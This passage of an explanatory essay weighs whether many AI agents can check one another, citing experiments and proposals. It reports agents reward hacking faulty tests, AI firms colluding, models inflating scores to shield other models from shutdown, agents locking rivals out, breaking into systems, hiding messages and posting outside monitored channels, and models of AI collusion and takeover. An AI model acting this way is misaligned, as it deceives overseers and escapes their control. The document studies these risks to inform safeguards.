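The Next Web reports that the same behavior appeared in other independent runs. Paglieri and colleagues argue that fixing the grader would not be enough, because agents would keep looking for new flaws. They recommend penalties that increase with repeated offenses and a procedure for settling disputes, drawing on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage shared resources. They also point out that the objectors discovered the cheating through the same library and message board that spread it. The objectors had no penalties to impose in this run, so it doesn't show whether they would have used them well.

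### When a warning works

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to examine how cheating spreads. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, but an honest agent could fail it or report it. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

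When the agents worked alone, 7% cheated. But when Vaid told lone agents in an added sentence that the system would accept any code that passed the tests, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. The instructions still forbade cheating, so these agents were apparently responding to what the system would accept rather than to the prohibition.

Agents working in teams could read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an honest teammate posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule. After the warning, 82% of agents cheated when the record marked the earlier cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the record did not show whether the system had accepted it.

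Correcting the record helped only partly. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced the share of agents who copied the cheat from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Those 59 had probably just learned a method that worked, since they can hardly have thought that the system approved.

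Repeated warnings worked better as long as the system had not visibly accepted the cheat. With one cheater on the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two warnings. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors and one planted agent always cheated. After three rounds, 30% of the agents were cheating when the honest ones stayed silent, compared with 12% when they posted warnings. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

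The agents' behavior also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model more likely to copy cheats than an OpenAI model, so the ranking of models may not hold elsewhere. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the experiments used programming problems with a single kind of flaw.

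### Fines for firms that divide a market

If agents respond to what a system enforces, penalties should work better than a written ban. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two AI-run firms that sold the same two products. In each round the firms decided how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could keep prices high if each took one product and left the other to its rival. Like price-fixing, this kind of market division makes customers pay more.

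The researchers compared three sets of rules. One group of firms had no restrictions, and another had a ban on collusion written into its instructions. For the third group, a separate program watched the market and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profits, then suspensions. The researchers ran each version 90 times, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three same-model pairs and three mixed pairs.

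| | No restrictions | Written ban | Monitoring and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more with it than without it. A penalty deters a firm that cares only about profit if its cost times the chance of receiving it is at least the gain from colluding. If dividing the market earns a firm an extra 100 and the program catches it half the time, the penalty must cost at least 200. Most firms still did not simply obey. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines.

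The program detected collusion partly with the same statistics the researchers used to measure it, so the firms may have learned only to avoid looking collusive. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms could game fixed thresholds. Total profits fell by about 16%, which suggests that competition did increase, though the fines account for some of the drop.

The firms also could not bribe, threaten or disable the program. A council facing its king has no such outside enforcer. The experiment is good evidence that enforcement works better than a written ban, but it does not show that agents can enforce rules against one another.

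### Simulated governments

A written charter seemed to have much more effect in an earlier experiment. In *Democracy-in-Silico*, Srinivasan and Patapati (2025) had 17 agents govern an imaginary country for ten legislative sessions. The agents were ten citizens, four legislators, a prime minister, a media agent and a mediator. DeepSeek-R1 played most of the roles, while GPT-4o served as mediator and judge. The researchers gave the agents made-up life stories with traumas and hidden aims, and put the country through a budget crisis and a water shortage.

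The researchers measured power-seeking with an index based on searching the agents' speeches, bills and media reports for language such as a proposal to ban the opposition from a debate. The index was 1.85 with minimal rules and free debate. It fell to 0.92 when the legislators and the prime minister had a charter with instructions to include minorities and put public welfare first, and to 0.45 when a mediator also guided the debates. The number of policies enacted rose from two to nine.

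These results come from a small number of runs. The researchers also designed a version with proportional representation, but their main results all come from first-past-the-post elections, so those results can't show whether the electoral system mattered. A more serious weakness is that the index searches for words, and the charter may have changed how the agents talked more than what they were willing to do. In the market experiment, where the researchers measured what the firms produced, a written ban hardly helped.

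*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) compared whole systems of government. AI agents played institutions such as a treasury and a parliament under three templates called communist, socialist and federal. The templates, which do not represent real countries, differed in how far they concentrated executive power and in how oversight worked. Another AI model looked for corruption in the transcripts, and human readers largely agreed with its judgments on a sample of 200 passages.

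The socialist template, which distributed authority and oversight, usually had the least corruption. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, agents directly abused authority or traded favors in none of the runs under the socialist template, 10% under the communist one and 60% under the federal one. With GPT-5 Mini, the figures were 30%, 75% and 42%. With one of Alibaba's small Qwen models, corruption occurred in every run under all three templates.

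The researchers conclude that the structure of government mattered more than the choice of model, except where corruption was nearly universal. Their figures support this for Claude and GPT-5 Mini, but not when the two smallest Qwen models are included. Across those four models, the average share of corrupt runs ranges from 23% for Claude to 80% for one of the Qwen models, while across the three government templates it ranges only from 40% to 61%. Each combination of model and template seems to have had only about ten runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

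*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a stricter separation of powers. Agents would vote on the rules, software would carry them out, and humans would judge disputes. Every agent would have a human owner who could lose a deposit if the agent misbehaved. The design also limits each agent to about 63% of the tasks. This limit is loose, since an agent just below it would still do more work than all the others combined.

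Ruan and Zhang plan to test the design on 200 agents, 15% of them adversarial. Halfway through, 15 more adversarial agents would join, including five that vote as a bloc. They predict that a group with the full system will complete more than 80% of its milestones and a group without rules fewer than 40%. As of April 2026, they had run only small pilot studies and had not yet chosen the main model, so there is no evidence yet that the design works. They acknowledge that it would offer no protection if most agents were hostile and the human judges were also compromised.

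### Checkers that side with those they check

In a society of agents, some members would have to judge others. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz asked seven leading models to assess another model in a fictional company, where an honest assessment would get that model shut down. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that all seven sometimes protected the other model, for example by inflating its scores, although nobody had asked them to.

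The researchers don't know why the models did this. The models did it more often for a model they had worked well with, but they also did it for one that had been uncooperative. These results suggest that keeping AI checkers apart from the models they assess, as Genoa kept its podestà apart from the clans, might reduce the problem but would not remove it.

Agents can also cooperate against the interests of the people they work for. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight sellers, each trying to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, the sellers agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed the channel, the sellers used the public listings to match one another's prices. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents coordinated without permission and broke into another company's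 systems. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, finds no evidence so far that any of those agents tried to report or stop the group.

Copies of one model tend to act alike even without communicating. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on a programming project, 18 of them independently gave their first piece of work the same name. If such copies check one another, a *correlated failure* is more likely, in which several checkers fail at once because they share a flaw. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring each model with a different one, ideally from another family.

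Using models from different companies should help with shared flaws, but may not help with shared interests. In the market experiment, pairs of firms running on different companies' models colluded about as much as pairs running on the same model, since both kinds of pairs could profit from it.

### Few experiments had a strongest member

Most of these studies can't show how a group would handle a member much stronger than the rest, because their agents were copies of one model with similar tools and abilities. The runs were also short. Athens took decades to deprive its allies of their fleets, and Stalin needed seven years to remove his rivals, while DeepMind's agents ran out of problems after 85 minutes. No agent had time to build up resources that the others lacked, so a rule that held in these experiments might still fail against a member that had more time to do so.

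Another experiment by Anthropic comes closest to a struggle for control. Anthropic gave three copies of a model access to the same computer system and told each to rewrite a program in a different language. The tasks were incompatible, and at first none of the agents knew about the others. They soon began to sabotage one another's work, and in many runs one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out. The agents started as equals, but whichever acted first could become dominant within hours.

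The researchers ran this 120 times with each model. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, a newer and more capable model, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In several of those, the agents held a contest for the best-performing version of the program, and the losers accepted the result. In one, an agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but that it was likely to win.

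In some runs with the Mythos models, one agent locked the others out and later restored their access, although they could no longer force it to. The truce therefore depended on how that model behaved when it was in control.

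## The arguments for and against relying on a society of AI agents

In Anthropic's experiment, some agents that had won control of a computer system later restored the others' access, although nothing forced them to. A society of AI agents needs rules that would work even if the winner chose not to share access. Researchers have proposed several sets of such rules, mostly borrowed from courts, markets and constitutions.

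### Rules for a society of agents

Evans and colleagues doubt that people can make billions of agents safe by correcting each one's behavior. They want institutions with fixed roles, like a courtroom, which needs a judge, lawyers and a jury but does not depend on which people fill those roles. Governments and companies would run AI systems that check one another. For example, a labor department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might review risk assessments made by the executive branch's AI.

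The courtroom comparison leaves out who chooses the people who fill each role. A courtroom protects people partly because the defendant can't appoint the judge. Queen Anne could appoint members of the House of Lords, and in 1712 she overcame its veto by adding new ones.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) offer a more detailed plan. They think that human-level general ability may first appear in a network of specialized agents that buy services from one another, rather than in a single model. In their plan, agents would trade in a market partly sealed off from the rest of the internet. Each agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner. Before taking on risky work, it would put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or carelessly. Automatic "circuit breakers" would slow or halt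 trading if, for instance, one group of agents suddenly took over much of the computing power.

These market rules are the first of four layers of defense. The others are safety tests that every agent must pass, constant monitoring by people and software, and outside law, including liability, insurance and measures against monopolies. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that the market is useful only if its agents can affect the real world, but any channel that lets them do so could also let them escape. People could approve the important actions, but agents might overwhelm or manipulate them.

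*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes seven general principles and applies them to scientific research by AI agents. Törnberg also runs an experimental journal for such agents.

| Principle | How a journal run by AI agents might apply it |
|---|---|
| Those who benefit must contribute | Operators of agents earn the right to submit papers by reviewing other papers |
| Those with authority must answer for it | Editors keep their authority only if they perform well, and authors can appeal |
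| Different kinds of judgment stay separate | One process decides whether a result is sound, another how much attention it deserves |
| Judgments stay independent | Reviewers use different models and record their views before seeing anyone else's |
| Criticism leads to correction | Replications earn rewards, and published results stay open to revision |
| People set the goals | People choose research priorities, and agents choose the methods |
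| The rules can change | Researchers compare different rules and revise those that work badly |

Törnberg treats these principles as hypotheses, because nobody knows how well lessons from human institutions will carry over to AI agents. He also expects side effects. Agents might write shallow reviews to earn credits, and openness that helps people watch the agents could also help the agents coordinate without permission.

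### Would weaker AIs unite against a leader?

One reason to prefer many AIs is that people get more than one chance to build a good one. An AI system is *aligned* if it pursues what people intend it to pursue. In a draft paper, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suppose that each powerful new system has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one system takes over the world, people have a 10% chance of a good outcome. If fifty systems share power, about five should be aligned, and the chance that at least one is aligned is over 99%. Those five could look after people's interests and form alliances, as small countries do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several powerful AIs would be safer than one, although people could become casualties of a long conflict between the AIs.

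This calculation assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. If developers train all fifty similarly, they may all turn out aligned or all misaligned, which brings the chance back toward 10%. Even if the systems are independent, the five aligned ones would have only about a tenth of the total strength and need allies.

AI systems that care about people might find allies among systems that don't, but that also don't want to be dominated. In multiplayer strategy games such as *Civilization*, a player with more land can raise a larger army and take still more land. Among experienced players, the weaker ones often recognize this danger and join forces before the leader becomes unstoppable. AI systems would probably recognize the danger too, and they could negotiate much faster than kings or city-states.

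The alliance has to form before the leader gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that all its rivals together could not stop it. How long the rivals have depends mainly on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and every system doubles its strength at the same steady rate.

| Time to double in strength | Leader's strength compared with each rival's | Rivals needed to outmatch it |
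|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times | 2 |
| 6 months | 2 times | 3 |
| 3 months | 4 times | 5 |
| 2 months | 8 times | 9 |
| 1 month | 64 times | 65 |

Five rivals could contain a leader with a six-month lead if strength doubles every three months, but not if it doubles every two. If each improvement requires training a new model for three to six months, that leader gets only one or two rounds ahead. Improvements to an agent's tools and software could come much faster.

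The leader could also attack before its rivals are ready. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, it wins if it can prepare an attack in less time than its lead plus the time a rival needs to prepare a defense. If the lead is 15 days, the attack takes 30 days to prepare and the defense takes 3, the rival is ready on day 18 and survives. If the lead is 60 days and the attack takes 6, the leader wins because it can attack before the rival starts preparing a defense. They think the leader is fairly likely to win, partly because an attacker needs to find only one hole in a computer network, while the defender has to close them all. They therefore look for ways to make their preferred outcome more likely.

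The strategy-game argument seems sound when the leader's advantage is small and easy to see. But historically, the weaker side seems to have often misjudged who the leader was. Stalin's colleagues could have united against him in 1924, but Zinoviev and Kamenev were more afraid of Trotsky. Also, an alliance against a dominant AI would protect its AI members but might not protect people.

### Could the AIs unite against people?

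In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) considers a world with twenty *superintelligences*, AI systems far more capable than any human, that all want different things. He thinks they would naturally "cooperate with each other but not with humanity." They could examine one another's code to work out which promises would hold. People couldn't understand the code well enough to do this, so the superintelligences would have no reason to include them in their agreements.

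He also thinks that people could not use one such system to check another. Suppose one superintelligence designs a machine and a second has to approve it. The designer could commit to sharing control of the future with any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify this commitment, both gain by deceiving the people who set up the check. The designer could also hide plans for a third AI in the machine. This AI would divide everything between the designer and the checker, and only the checker would be able to recognize it.

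Yudkowsky in effect puts people in the position of the weak third group in Weingast's game. The two stronger groups let the ruler rob the third because they share the profit. European colonial powers behaved much like those two stronger groups. They fought one another for centuries, but in 1884–1885 they met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming African land, with no African rulers present. A few countries benefited from European rivalries. Ethiopia, for example, bought weapons from several European powers and defeated Italy in 1896. But most African states lost their independence despite the rivalries among their conquerors.

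Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replies in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that the world will contain many capable AI systems before any one of them can easily overpower humanity. Aligned ones could speed up safety research, demonstrate the danger convincingly, and use up the opportunities a hostile AI would need to grow quickly. But he agrees that people would have very little chance of keeping control if extremely powerful unaligned systems were already running. The two mainly disagree about whether weaker AIs can do enough useful work before such systems exist.

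Designers can also make secret deals between AI systems harder. They can give each system one narrow task, erase its memory between tasks, and show it only the information it needs. They can have many different critics examine a proposal, so that a single honest one could expose a deception. These measures take time and money, so developers in a hurry may skip them. *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* suggests adapting methods people use to fight collusion, including audits, penalties, and leniency for those who inform on the rest. It also lists several difficulties, such as telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation and deciding which agent started the collusion.

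Yudkowsky's objection is strongest for systems that people can no longer understand. Engineers can study and reduce secret cooperation among today's agents, though the sellers who matched one another's prices without a private channel show that it can be hard to eliminate.

### Copying and competition

An agent with enough computing power can quickly make a hundred copies of itself, while a person who wants a hundred loyal followers has to recruit them. If every agent has one vote, it and its copies can outvote everyone else, much as Anne did with her new lords.

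Copying also weakens punishment. An agent with a bad reputation can return under a new name, and a fine may mean little to one copy if the others keep the profit. Leniency for informers works on criminals because each wants to save himself, but a copy may care only about the goal it shares with the rest. Törnberg would therefore hold the people or organizations behind the agents responsible. Tomašev and colleagues would also trace every agent created by another agent back to a legal owner. This should work well for agents that stay inside the system, but not for one that copies itself onto stolen computers.

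Competition creates a slower problem. Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Suppose careful agents start with 90% of a market and grow by 10% a month, while careless ones grow by 12%. After about ten years, the careless agents have half the market, even though no agent has changed its values. If owners copy whichever agents earn the most, the change could come much sooner.

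Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, and taxes on agents that harm others. Both policies require someone to measure safety reliably, and the researchers acknowledge that the risks of a complex task are often hard to estimate in advance. An advantage of a market with many AIs is that people can learn from early failures and replace a bad system with a better one, whereas they may not get another try if a single system has already taken control.

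Even agents that each serve their owners faithfully can do harm together. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment* points out that they may overuse a shared resource or repeatedly punish each other in retaliation. It concludes that researchers should test agents together with the rules that govern them, since a model that behaves well alone may not do so in a group.

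### The six historical conditions among AI agents

The first condition was that the other members together be stronger than the dominant one. Among AI agents, strength depends more on computing power than on numbers, because an agent can use spare computing power to run copies of itself. Strength should therefore be easier to limit than it was in the past, since people can count the chips in a data center, while Florence had no practical way to cap Cosimo de' Medici's connections. The limit would have to apply to an owner and all of its agents together, or a dominant member could evade it by dividing itself into many small ones.

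An agent's rule-breaking could be easier to detect than a king's. Software can record every transaction in a log that nobody can alter, while in Svolik's account a dictator's allies have to guess what he is doing. But agents have already found ways to communicate outside the channels people were watching. Clark describes OpenAI agents that were supposed to read the internet without writing to it. They found a way to post on an obscure German wiki and left 18,000 messages there, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. Törnberg reports that in the OpenAI break-in of July 2026, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the intrusion.

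Agents can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, and a complete log is of little use if people can't understand those messages. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* describes an experiment in which a model had secret bad news about Microsoft that it could not reveal. When someone asked about investing in the company, it replied with a remark about clouds on the horizon. Human readers were puzzled, but a second model decoded the warning.

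Clear rules also let agents stay just below the thresholds that trigger an alarm, so Tomašev and colleagues want to keep some of those thresholds secret. But a group can act together against a breach only if everyone knows what counts as one. Tax authorities publish the law but keep secret how they choose whom to audit, and the same approach could work for AI agents.

The third condition was that the checkers have means of their own. Designers can easily provide these, for instance by letting agents challenge suspicious work or freeze a deposit. The whistleblowers in DeepMind's experiment had no such powers. It is harder to stop the dominant member from taking these powers away. An agent's powers exist only as permissions on a computer, so whoever controls the computer can remove them, much as Xi Jinping could dismiss his generals. Tomašev and colleagues recognize that powerful people or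 the AI agents themselves might capture the central system that enforces the rules and disable it or use it as a weapon.

The clearest difference between the historical successes and failures was whether the dominant member needed those who checked it, and that need looks weakest among AI agents. Kings needed other people to collect taxes and sail ships. A dominant AI could use copies of itself for almost any job, so it would depend on other agents less than sultans with imported soldiers depended on local lords. Specialized agents might still be cheaper to hire than to replace, but an AI seeking control could accept the extra cost.

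For now, AI agents need people, who own the chips and power plants and could cut off access to them. This resembles Parliament's control of taxes after 1688, and it may be the most useful constraint available. But it works only if the owners are willing to use it. A company that earns most of its money from one AI system would find it hard to switch that system off, much as Florence found it hard to do without Cosimo de' Medici's loans. AI agents would also need people less as robots took over construction and repair.

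Acting early is much harder when AI agents move so quickly. The cheating in DeepMind's experiment spread to every remaining problem in 27 minutes, before most committees could have met. Automatic circuit breakers could respond in time, and Tomašev and colleagues would trigger them when an agent's strength rises suddenly, even if it has done no harm. They might detect a jump in its computing power, in the number of agents it creates, or in its success on difficult tasks. The historical cases, most clearly the Delian League, support limits of this kind. But false alarms would be expensive, and owners who lose money to them will press for looser limits.

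The last condition was that checkers must not gain from the conduct they are supposed to stop. Giving agents different owners and tasks should help. But agents that share training may also share goals, and in the Berkeley and Santa Cruz experiment AI models protected other models though nobody had promised them a reward. It is harder to remove a preference that several models learned from the same data than to forbid a podestà to marry into a local clan.

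### Five monitors and one shared flaw

Shared training can make a system of checks fail even when no agent is trying to help another. Tomašev and colleagues expect their layers of defense to be robust enough together if the layers mostly fail for different reasons. A simple calculation shows how much the combined defense depends on that condition.

Suppose that five monitors watch an agent and that each misses a breach 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all five miss the same breach is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance of a correlated failure, in which a shared flaw makes all five miss the breach. The probability that they all miss it rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00032, or about 10%, which is more than 300 times as high.

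Adding five more monitors of the same kind would leave the chance of missing a breach at about 10%. Reducing the chance of a shared flaw to 2% would lower it to about 2%, so adding a different kind of monitor helps much more than adding another copy. Even so, the five flawed monitors together do better than one monitor that misses a fifth of all breaches.

Testing the monitors one at a time would not reveal the shared flaw. If the flaw hides 10% of breaches and each monitor separately misses 11% of the rest, each misses about 20% in total, the same as a fully independent monitor. A tester would have to check whether they all miss the *same* breaches. The calculation also assumes that breaches happen at random, but an agent that discovers the shared flaw can use it every time, as DeepMind's agents did with the faulty grader.

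### The case for a single designed system

A single system in control would face no rivals that gain by skipping safety checks, and nobody would have to keep a balance among agents that grow at different speeds. But people would depend entirely on that one system's design.

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes limiting that risk by giving a superintelligence the narrow job of keeping the peace. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a "night-watchman state" that protects people from violence and theft and does little else. The proposal assumes that researchers have largely learned how to align AI, but that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence and might go to war over it. The two countries and other major powers would agree on the watchman's duties and inspect its training.

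If one country prepared to invade another, the watchman would first warn the invader that the attack would fail. If the invader went ahead, the watchman would destroy its weapons without hurting anyone. It would also stop large-scale bioterrorism and the creation of rival superintelligences that it had not checked. As it improved itself, it could allow other AIs to become more capable too. The major powers could change its duties or retire it, but only by consensus.

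*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, applies the same idea to space. If settlers in one galaxy attacked another, the news could take millions of years to reach the neighbors, and each might prefer to strengthen its own defenses and leave the punishment to someone else. A rogue settlement could also cause suffering on an enormous scale or, if physics allows it, destroy everything within reach. Forethought therefore proposes that every spacecraft sent to settle another star system carry a watchman that would keep a decisive strategic advantage there, enforce a few universal rules, and otherwise let the inhabitants govern themselves.

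Forethought describes serious drawbacks. A badly written set of rules might last indefinitely and prevent moral progress, while rules that are too easy to change would let rogue groups escape them. The watchmen would have to conduct extensive surveillance, which some people would regard as a loss of freedom in itself. And if all the watchmen were identical, one bug could disable or corrupt them all.

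Whether using different designs would help with this last problem depends on how much damage one failure can do. Suppose that each design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. With one design everywhere, there is a 1% chance that all the watchmen fail, while with a hundred independent designs, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails. A hundred designs are safer if a failure harms only one star system, because the others survive, but a single design is much safer if one rogue star system can destroy all the rest. The five monitors were different because any one of them could catch a breach that the others had missed.

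A watchman would be designed to fail most of the six historical conditions. Nobody could outmatch it, and it would not need anyone's cooperation. But it would not necessarily behave like an unchecked king, who could change his mind after taking power and whose subjects had no way to inspect his intentions beforehand. If engineers could prove that an AI would enforce only a few narrow rules, people could rely on it without being able to punish it. Nobody can yet prove this about a large AI model, and Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without such a guarantee.

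Building the watchman could also be dangerous. Foresight Institute argues that a country that expects a rival to gain permanent control of the world has a strong reason to attack first, even if it is wrong. A watchman that the major powers build together would reduce this danger, provided each can verify that the others have not hidden a back door in it. They would also have to agree in advance on difficult cases, such as what the watchman should do if China attacks Taiwan.

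### Combining the two

*A night-watchman ASI* also considers dividing the watchman's powers. One system could decide what to do, a second could check that the decision follows the rules, and a third could carry it out. This would protect against a fault in one of them, but much less against a flaw they all share. In another version, an American watchman and a Chinese one would oversee different parts of the world. They would resemble the two clans of Genoa, which kept the peace only while they were about equally strong. The proposal also doesn't settle who would decide if the two watchmen disagreed.

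The main plans for a society of agents also combine mutual checks with other safeguards. Tomašev and colleagues require every agent to be aligned before it enters the market, so they don't expect rivalry to make dangerous agents safe. Törnberg wants people to keep authority over goals and acceptable risks. Evans and colleagues want both people and AIs to hold positions in the institutions they propose. These plans use mutual checks to catch failures of alignment, which is more realistic than using the checks as a substitute for alignment.

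The historical cases suggest a mixture in which many agents do the work while people keep control of something all the agents need, most obviously computing power. A public body could ration it and cut off any owner whose agents grew too strong. To make the body less worth capturing, its founders could give its officials short terms, audit them, and bar them from business ties with those they supervise, as Genoa did with its podestà. They could also let the body switch computers off but not run powerful AI systems of its own. It would still need governments willing to back it against their own largest companies, and it would lose control if AI systems learned to build and run chip factories and power plants without human help.
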